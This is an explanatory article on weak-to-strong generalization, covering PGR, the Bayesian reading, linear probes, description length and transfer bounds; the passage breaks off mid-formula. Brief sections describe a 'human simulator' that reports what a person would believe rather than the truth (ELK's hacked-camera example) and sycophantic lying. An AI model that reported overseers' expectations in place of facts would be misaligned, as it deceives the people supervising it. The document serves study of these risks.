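# How pretrained representations decide what a weakly supervised model generalizes to

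## Weak labels, pretrained models and the question of what is learned

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable pretrained AI model to outperform the less capable labeller that supplied its training labels. Researchers study it because people may soon have to train models on work that nobody can fully check, such as very long programs, and the labels for such work will contain mistakes that nobody can remove beforehand. A model trained on flawed labels may learn what the labeller meant, the labeller's mistakes, or something else that happens to fit the labels. Which of these it learns depends largely on what it learned during pretraining.

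### Pretraining, fine-tuning and weak labels

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each layer, the network turns its input into a long vector of numbers, its internal activations, which is the model's representation of the input. The vector comes to encode whatever helps prediction, without anyone specifying what it should contain. This can include the topic of a passage, its sentiment, or whether a statement is true. A final layer, the unembedding, converts the representation into a score for every possible next token.

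To turn such a model into a classifier, developers replace its final layer with a new one that has an output for each class. If they train only this layer and freeze the rest of the network, the new layer is called a linear probe. They can also fine-tune the whole network, which can change the representation. Both methods need labelled examples, but far less data than pretraining, so most of the distinctions the classifier can draw come from pretraining.

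Suppose a labeller has to mark answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. The labeller marks accurately on familiar topics, but on unfamiliar ones marks confident answers as correct and hesitant answers as incorrect. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are either confident and correct or hesitant and incorrect, so tone and truth agree. They disagree on the other 200, and the labeller knows the science for half of those. The concept "this answer is correct" then matches 900 of the 1,000 labels, and so does the concept "this answer sounds confident", where a concept is a function from inputs to labels. Correctness is the wanted concept and confidence is its rival. The labels alone cannot distinguish between them, even though a confident but false answer is incorrect under the wanted concept and correct under the rival.

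Labels like these are weak labels. Some of their errors may be random, but the ones in the example are systematic, meaning they follow a rule that a model can learn.

### The experiment

Burns and his co-workers at OpenAI turned this situation into something measurable in December 2023. In place of a fallible person, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the weak supervisor and a larger one as the student. For the language tasks they went through these steps:

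1. They split each dataset in half, keeping examples that shared a question or premise together, and fine-tuned the small model on the first half with correct labels.
2. They ran this supervisor on the second half, which it had not seen. Its predictions became the weak labels. These were soft labels, meaning probabilities (0.7 for "correct", say) instead of plain verdicts.
3. They fine-tuned the larger pretrained model on the second half, using only the weak labels.
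4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task when the labels are right.

The team then scored all three models against correct test labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The 22 language datasets covered ethics, commonsense reasoning, inference and sentiment, and the team converted each into a balanced yes-or-no task on which guessing scores 50%. The new output layer had two outputs, initialized with the unembedding weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The team trained for at most two passes over the data and chose the stopping point by agreement with held-out weak labels, so no correct label influenced the language-task students.

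Two further tasks were harder. In chess, the model read the moves before a puzzle and had to produce the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions as the training signal when they tune assistants with reinforcement learning, so this task is the closest to actual practice.

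### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that the student performed as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. A PGR of 0 means that the student performed the same as its supervisor, and a negative value means it performed worse.

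In one of their side experiments, AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear probe on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels. The probe reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore beat AlexNet by 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%.

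With a larger DINO network, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. It gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of about 42%. This second student was more accurate than the first but had a lower PGR. PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, not how good the resulting model is. It also becomes unstable when the supervisor and ceiling are close together, because the denominator approaches zero.

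### What plain fine-tuning achieved

On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some large chess students scored lower after fine-tuning on weak labels than the same pretrained model did without any fine-tuning. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never passed 20%.

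The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to measure. (On four others every model scored almost perfectly.)

These numbers no longer show how much weak supervision can achieve. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and got a PGR of 0.23, after which a team of AI agents found methods that reached 0.97. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Such methods add something to plain training on weak labels, as did the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues tried in 2023. The results of plain training are still the right place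 to start an explanation, because it uses only a pretrained model and a set of weak labels.

The language models' pretraining text probably contained many of the tasks in some form, written by people who knew the answers. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the right behaviour unusually easy to bring out. The DINO experiment is some reassurance, since its student was pretrained without any classification labels.

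### Why any gain is a puzzle

Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that simply fits them would copy its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. To do better, the student has to disagree with its supervisor, mainly where the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with half of its errors gains 15 percentage points. If the student also disagrees with correct answers on 5% of the questions, its accuracy is 80%. A student that disagreed at random would lose accuracy, because the supervisor gives more correct answers than wrong ones.

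So the student has to fall short of its training objective, mostly where the labels are wrong. A small model's errors depend on the input, so they need not average out as random errors would. The larger student could learn to reproduce them, because the supervisor already computes them and the student has enough capacity. The intended task must therefore be quicker to fit than the supervisor's errors, given where the student starts. Consistent with this, when the gap between the models was large, student accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell before one full pass over the data, as the student began to copy supervisor errors.

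Pretraining is the obvious source of that difference, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 154 snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each one on weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Within each series, only the amount of pretraining varied. Early snapshots (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat the supervisor, even though they had the same architecture and size as the later ones that did, so a large network is not enough on its own. The later snapshots' accuracy levelled off short of perfect. The study covered only two tasks, both reward modelling, so it is unknown where the turning point falls on other tasks.

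This process is usually called elicitation, because the weak labels bring out something that pretraining has already put in place. Elicitation can work even if pretraining has not isolated the exact concept. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed the target feature down to a small subspace without finding its direction. They prove that training on a weak model's outputs can find the direction. Their proof also assumes that the training inputs lie almost entirely in that subspace, which is a strong assumption for real data.

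### The Bayesian reading

EleutherAI offers a compact way to think about all this. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, since the heuristics produced them. The pretrained student, however, behaves as if it had a higher prior on the truth. Bayes' rule says how the two combine. For any two concepts A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid A)}{P(\text{labels} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

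The first ratio on the right is the evidence, and the second is the prior.

For the science answers, correctness matches 900 of the 1,000 labels, while the labeller's full procedure (mark accurately on familiar topics, go by tone elsewhere) matches all of them. If a learner expects any label to match the concept behind it nine times in ten, each of the 100 mismatches favours the procedure over correctness by a factor of 9. Together they favour it by 9¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵ to 1.

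That is only about 317 bits of evidence against the truth, the equivalent of forty characters of plain text. If correctness is already a prominent direction in the representation, it takes very few bits to specify. Specifying the labeller's procedure requires a record of which topics the labeller knows, which will not fit in forty characters. With 100,000 labels of the same kind, the evidence grows to about four thousand characters' worth, and the record might fit in that. Because the prior stays fixed while the evidence accumulates, enough data always ends up favouring the labeller's errors, which is the zero-PGR limit.

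*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) distinguishes a prior, which is a distribution over hypotheses, from an initial setting of a network's weights, which is a single hypothesis. Its objection concerns a different training method but also applies to plain fine-tuning, which has only the initial setting. In fine-tuning, "prior" is shorthand for which functions training reaches first from that setting.

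A pretrained model can serve as a literal prior, and its effect shrinks as the training set grows, as the arithmetic suggests. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) describes a penalty on the size of a fine-tuning update that is mathematically a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained model. The penalty lowered accuracy on the smallest training sets, where it kept the model near its starting point, and made little difference with about a thousand examples or more.

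The distinction has practical consequences, because a pull towards the old weights is a cruder thing than a prior over whole concepts. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, treat the pretrained model as a weighted mixture of concepts and the supervisor as a distorted version of the right one. In their model, fine-tuning with a pull of strength η towards the pretrained average leaves an expected squared error of at least

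$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{supervisor}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \epsilon_{\text{pretrained}}^2$$

where each ε is the bias of the model named. With equal biases and η = 1, this floor is half the supervisor's squared error. Fine-tuning can improve on the supervisor, in other words, but it cannot reach the truth by blending two wrong answers. That is compatible with the partial recovery in the 2023 experiments.

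In their example, they wanted GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. The weak supervisor, Falcon 7B, supplied pirate answers with factual errors, such as the claim that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. After fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 failed to produce a single rhyme for "instruct", which the original model did easily. When the team instead put the weak answers in the prompt as examples and asked GPT-3.5 for new answers, it kept the pirate voice and correctly named Paul Newman as the actor. The examples had shifted the model towards a concept it already had, the pirate persona, without passing on the supervisor's mistakes about films.

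A method can also use Bayes' rule explicitly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a technique from Anthropic's AI agents that takes the pretrained model's own preferences as the prior, estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies from example to example, and computes corrected labels from the two. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. In production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's preferences between replies, as the team measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that a better way of questioning the model would have revealed stronger preferences.

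### When the prior favours a rival concept

In the science example, correctness and confidence each match 900 of the 1,000 labels, so which one the student learns depends only on the prior. Bayes' rule adds no preference for the truth, and more labels of the same kind would not change the result. The labeller is right on 90% of the answers, and the ceiling is 100%. A student that learns correctness scores 100%, for a PGR of 1, while one that learns confidence scores 80%, for a PGR of −1. Both students are trained on the same labels and differ only in the pretrained model they start from.

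EleutherAI suggests that if one trains a student, uses it to relabel the data, trains a fresh copy on the new labels and repeats this many times, the process may settle on whatever function is most salient to the model, even if that function is unrelated to the task. In its trial, two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve results.

Alignment researchers worry most that a model will learn to predict the labeller's judgement instead of the truth. The term "latent knowledge" comes from this discussion. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and internally encodes whether someone has tampered with them. People train it to answer questions about what is really happening. In a version from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a diamond is either safe or has been stolen while a hacked camera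 still shows it in place. A model that has learned to report the facts gives different answers in the two cases, while a "human simulator", which has learned to predict what a person looking at the screen would say, gives the same answer in both. The human simulator also fits every training label, because it reproduces the process that generated them.

In the 2023 experiments, the students were less likely to learn to imitate their supervisors because pretraining had not prepared them to reproduce a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that to change when the supervisors are people. A model pretrained on human writing is likely to have a detailed and prominent representation of what people think and say, including their errors. Pretraining and the labels would then both favour imitating the supervisor, and plain fine-tuning would do nothing to prevent it.

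## Checking whether the pretrained model represents the concept

Weak labels work best when they only have to bring out a concept the model already learned in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, it is therefore worth checking whether the pretrained model represents both the wanted concept and its likely rivals. For the labeller who marks science answers partly by tone, these are "this answer is correct" and "this answer sounds confident". Two ways to check are training a small classifier on the model's activations and prompting the model with the question.

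### Training a linear probe

A linear probe reads a vector, h, that the frozen model computes from an input. For a yes-or-no concept it outputs

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where μ is the average vector in the training set and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w, which is a direction in the space of activations. Inputs whose vectors lie far along that direction get a "yes".

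Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They probed Llama and Gemma models for the truth of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France":

1. Run each statement through the model and save the vector at the final token, at every layer. (The final token's vector can draw on the whole statement, though averaging the vectors of all the tokens can also work.) Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each vector.
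2. Set aside 30% of the statements for testing.
3. Subtract the training average and fit w on the other 70%, with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.
4. Score the probe on the statements it has not seen.

The probe's score was AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

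The choice of layer matters more than it appears from these scores. On the city statements, the probe was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when Poulis and colleagues tested the probes on negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country go together, which gives the right answer only when the statement isn't negated. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. A held-out test from the same dataset can't reveal this problem, so it is safer to choose the layer by performance on a second dataset with different wording. The best layer also depends on the subject, since the truth of arithmetic statements became readable much later in the network than the truth of simple facts.

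Choosing the labelled examples used to train a probe takes as much care as choosing the layer. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A linear classifier, or probe, can predict both the type of bird and the background from a pretrained image model's features. With a ResNet-50 network, an ordinary probe for the type of bird scored 83.1% overall but only 60.2% on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. Probes trained on photographs with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9% on the worst combination, using the same frozen features. The features therefore already represented the type of bird, and the ordinary probe scored poorly because it relied on the background, which was correlated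 with the type of bird in its training data.

Probing for correctness in the science answers requires trusted labels and roughly equal numbers of confident and hesitant answers among both the correct and the incorrect ones. The same answers can be used to train a second probe for confidence. A probe trained on the weak labels instead tests what it learns from those labels, which may be correctness, confidence, or a mixture of the two.

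### Why accuracy alone misleads

Even with good labels, a probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this with a control task. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

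| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the second can memorize almost any labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also help, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping did not help reliably. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that probes can identify words more easily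 from it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a standard check, but they have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve Hewitt and Liang's control task for every word in the training set, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the pretrained one. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorize and how easily the probe can tell words apart in a given representation.

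When the method is applied to whole statements, the random labels have to belong to something that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as the topic of a question. If every statement gets its own random label, any probe will score 50% on new statements, which will make selectivity look better than it is.

### Measuring extractability in bits

Extractability is how easily a probe can read a concept from a representation. Accuracy measures only how well the trained probe predicts the concept's labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure the effort needed to reach that accuracy, by calculating how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

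The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, move to the next block, and continue to the end. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it, so good predictions make short messages. If each label has K possible values and there are B blocks, the first of which holds m labels, the total is

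$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_b(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here yⱼ is the label of example j, hⱼ is its representation, and p_b is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before block b. A smaller L means higher extractability.

Suppose there are 64 science answers, with blocks ending at 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the probe's average losses per label are as follows.

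| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | "Is correct" | "Sounds confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | 8 × 1 = 8 bits | 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| 9–16 | 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 bits | 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits |
| 17–32 | 16 | 16 × 0.75 = 12 bits | 16 × 0.25 = 4 bits |
| 33–64 | 32 | 32 × 0.5 = 16 bits | 32 × 0.125 = 4 bits |
| Total | | 44 bits | 20 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 64 bits. In the last block, 0.5 bits per label corresponds to a probability of 0.71 on the right label, and 0.125 bits to a probability of 0.92. If the probe gives every label in the block those probabilities, its accuracy is 100% for both concepts. Description length still shows that confidence is far easier to extract, so a student trained on labels that fit both concepts might learn confidence.

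Voita and Titov found the same kind of contrast in real data. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The real tags took 96 kilobits to send, and the random ones took 515. One layer lower, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description length, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

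The method also gives a rough estimate of the prior in Bayes' rule. To estimate how many bits it takes to specify the concept, subtract the bits needed to encode the labels with a probe trained on all of them from the total code length. If encoding the labels with that probe takes 4 bits for each concept in the example, specifying correctness takes 40 bits and specifying confidence takes 16. The 24-bit difference would correspond to a prior of 2²⁴, or about 17 million to 1, in favour of confidence. This number is only suggestive, because the calculation holds the representation fixed, while fine-tuning the whole network can change it.

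### Allowing for what the text gives away

A probe with high selectivity and a short code may still be detecting only the wording of the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests for this by training classifiers on the text alone, using counts of short runs of characters and words. A probe has to score higher than these classifiers before its score is evidence that the model computes anything beyond the wording.

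Garg applied this to published probes for truth. On two datasets that compare numbers, the text classifiers scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe's success there shows little about the model. But when the text classifiers were trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, they scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the floor. Another set of probes, for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status, scored 0.94 to 0.98. The text classifiers scored nearly as high, 0.92 to 0.98, because the conversations in the dataset were written to reveal those attributes.

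If the floor is high, the dataset cannot show whether the model has the concept, so the probe should be tested on inputs where the wording no longer helps.

### Whether truth directions transfer

The direction w of a probe trained on true and false statements is often called a truth direction. If models had a single truth direction, a probe trained on easy statements could check for the concept "this is true" on any task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that truth probes generalize well and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated.

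But Poulis and colleagues later found that probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without it, so a probe should use the same prompt format as the planned fine-tuning. These experiments covered models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

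*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. This failure is the most worrying for weak supervision because, in sycophancy, what a person believes differs from the truth.

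The model may still have a general representation of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it worked on every one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of made-up content, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Training on three datasets together improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points on the instruction-tuned models whose gains the paper breaks down, but by at most about 5 points on the older GPT-2 models.

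So a failed transfer may only mean that training found a narrow direction even though a broader one existed. But finding the broader one required labelled examples from many domains, and it may not cover the next domain. The practical approach is to collect some trusted labels on the task itself, including cases where the truth conflicts with what the labeller is likely to believe.

Probe results from a chat model may be misleading about the pretrained model that one plans to fine-tune. In the pretrained version of the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

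### A decodable concept may go unused

A concept is decodable if the position of h along some direction differs between the two classes. The model uses that direction only if changing h along it changes the output. A probe tests whether the concept is decodable, but not whether the model uses the direction, since later layers may ignore the information.

Causal interventions test the second. One kind removes a direction from the activations, and another replaces the activations from one input with those from another. A third, steering, adds a multiple of the direction:

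$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

If steering along a direction changes the model's answers in the expected way, the direction affects them. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one domain increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general truth direction reduced the difference by 0.07.

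The general direction was therefore readable but did not help the model answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which makes it poorly suited to a test of factual knowledge. The effects were also small, so the result is weak evidence about how the model works.

To predict what a student will learn, we don't need to show that the pretrained model uses the concept. Fine-tuning adds a new output layer, which can draw on any direction in the final representation, including one that had no effect on the outputs before. That is how the Waterbirds probe came to rely on backgrounds. A probe shows what is available to such a layer. An intervention shows what the model's current answers depend on, so it becomes more informative after fine-tuning, when it can help explain the student's answers.

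### Asking the model directly

Prompting needs few or no labels and no access to activations. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt describes the task and gives the input. In few-shot prompting, it also includes some solved examples.

Burns and colleagues compared zero-shot and few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks, covering science questions, reading comprehension, social reasoning and ethics. The science prompt introduced a question and an answer and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. The few-shot prompts contained five correctly labeled examples, and the fine-tuning also used correct labels. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply in the larger models. In the largest, few-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

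A good score from a prompt is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge and that it is easy to bring out. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the smaller models could do much better on the same tasks after fine-tuning. Probes can also miss knowledge. When Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final layer with correct labels, the probes averaged 72%, compared with 82% for fine-tuning.

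Prompts with five weakly labeled examples did worse than prompts with correctly labeled ones. For smaller students, they also did worse than plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but for the largest they matched or beat it. Prompting can miss a concept that the model represents, because a pretrained model continues text and the likeliest continuation is what a person would write. On questions that people usually get wrong, the model may give the popular answer even if it represents the correct one.

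A single answer can also miss knowledge that the model has only weakly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, looked for such knowledge using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term a code (for mitochondrion, GO:0005739). Before any fine-tuning, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one of the 50 answers was right.

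They then fine-tuned the model on 400 terms for 20 passes, testing it after each pass on terms it had not trained on. The model had got 379 of these wrong at the start, and only 22 of them (5.8%) became correct at any point. Latent knowledge was the best predictor of which ones did, and almost none of the terms without it became correct. At any given stage, a term with latent knowledge was about 14 times as likely to become correct as one without, after allowing for how often the term and its code appear in the literature. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 43, because so few terms became correct.

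Even so, latent knowledge didn't guarantee that a term would become correct. Of the about 40 held-out terms that had it, at least 18 or so never did. Latent knowledge also didn't reliably keep terms correct, since 24 of the 43 that were correct at the start became incorrect at some point during training.

In a separate run that tested memorization, the model trained on 800 codes from a catalogue of medical symptoms. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the codes for which it had latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest, taking an average of 2.9 passes for the first group and 11.4 for the second. Fine-tuning could teach the model facts that were in the labels even when it had no latent knowledge of them, but it hardly ever supplied facts missing from the labels unless the model had latent knowledge of them from pretraining. All the labels in this study were correct, so it does not show how latent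 knowledge affects what a model learns from a supervisor's mistakes.

The test suits facts with many possible answers. Fifty random guesses from the ontology's 39,354 codes would have about one chance in 800 of including the right one. On a yes-or-no question, one right answer in 50 is not evidence that the model knows the fact. Sampling can also miss weak knowledge. If the model gives the right code 1% of the time, 50 samples will include it only about 39% of the time.

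### The objection that the model had simply seen the answers

The pretraining text in the 2023 experiments probably contained many of the tasks along with their answers, a problem that Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". A student that seems to outperform its supervisor may therefore be recalling better supervision from pretraining. Future models might instead learn from their own experience, with no human answers to imitate, and what they learn might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting even more than those of fine-tuning, because prompting works best on text similar to the pretraining data.

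The objection is right about the gene codes. A code is arbitrary, so a model can hardly know it without having read it. Held-out terms were also more likely to become correct if their codes appeared often in biomedical papers. But many concepts are not arbitrary, and a model might form them from regularities in its data without ever seeing a label.

The experiment in which AlexNet supervised DINO tests that possibility, because DINO saw no class labels in pretraining and can't be prompted for an answer. The team trained the probes on 40,000 photographs with AlexNet's labels and tested them on another 10,000, all from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted by what each picture shows. The probes recovered roughly half of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. DINO stayed frozen, so the features they used must have come from its pretraining on unlabelled images.

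This answers the strongest form of the objection, that weak supervision can only recover labels the model has already seen. It doesn't show whether weak supervision would also work for knowledge beyond what people have, because ImageNet's categories are visible things that people can already recognize and name, and AlexNet was already right about more than half of the photographs.

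## How pretraining reduces the number of labels needed

If pretraining has already given a model the features that a task depends on, the model only has to learn from the labels how to combine them. This takes far fewer labels than learning the features as well, and statistical theory can estimate how many fewer. The theory also implies a limit on weak supervision, because extra labels average out random errors but can leave systematic ones in place.

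### Many tasks, one representation

The simplest model of the saving assumes that many tasks depend on the same few features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse a linear version. Each input x is a list of d numbers, which a matrix B reduces to a much shorter list of k features, Bᵀx. Task t combines these features using its own k weights, wₜ, so its labels are

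$$y = w_t \cdot B^\top x + z$$

where z is random noise with variance σ² that does not depend on the input.

Learning has two stages. The first stands in for pretraining. The learner has n₁ labelled examples from each of T source tasks and finds the B and the weights that together fit all of them best. In the second stage it keeps B fixed and fits k new weights to n₂ labels from the target task, much as a linear probe does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared error on the target task, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is at most

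$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right)$$

The first term is the error in the representation. B has dk entries, and all n₁T source examples help to estimate them. The second term comes from estimating k weights with n₂ labels. A learner without pretraining must estimate d weights from the same n₂ labels, which gives an error of about σ²d/n₂.

The bound requires the source tasks to cover the target. There must be at least 2k source tasks, with weights spread fairly evenly over all k features, and their inputs must vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The bound also requires n₁ to be well above d and n₂ to be well above k.

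Some version of the first condition is unavoidable. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, point out that if the source tasks use only k − 1 of the k features, no amount of source data gives information about the remaining one. By analogy, a language model may not have learned a distinction that never helped it predict text, however much text it read.

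The source tasks do not have to be learnable individually. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an estimator that weights each input by its squared label and then finds the k directions in which the weighted inputs vary most. With normally distributed d-dimensional inputs and on the order of dk tasks, it can recover the features from a few examples per task, too few to learn any single task.

### An example with 2,000 labels

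For inputs with d = 10,000 numbers, k = 20 shared features and a noise variance of 1, the bound gives these errors, again without constants and logarithms.

| Source data | Target labels | Error from the representation | Error from the target weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 5 | 5 |
| None | 1,000,000 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 tasks × 100,000 examples | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
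| 40 tasks × 50,000 examples | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 40 tasks × 50,000 examples | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

Without source data, 2,000 labels cannot determine 10,000 weights. If the part of the label that depends on the input also has a variance of about 1, an error of 5 is worse than always predicting the average label. With plenty of source data, the same 2,000 labels work nearly as well as a million would when training from scratch. The source data therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of d/k, or 500.

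With only 40 source tasks, the representation is the main source of error, and ten times as many target labels barely help. Tripuraneni and colleagues write the error as δ² + k/n₂, where δ is the sine of the largest angle between the learned feature space and the true one, k is the number of features, and n₂ is the number of target labels. Learning from scratch has an error of d/n₂, where d is the input dimension. If δ² is 0.1 and d is 10,000, the two errors are equal at about 100,000 labels. With more labels than that, a frozen representation has a larger error than learning from scratch.

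These figures are averages over target tasks that draw on the features evenly. The error can be up to k times larger for a particular task, which may depend mostly on the feature that pretraining estimated worst. The bound from Tripuraneni and colleagues covers any single target task and includes this extra factor of k in the first term. In the third row of the table, this factor would raise the representation error from 0.002 to 0.04, which is the more relevant figure for someone interested in one particular concept.

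Real networks are not linear. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the analysis to nonlinear representations and other measures of error. In the notation used above, their bound is roughly

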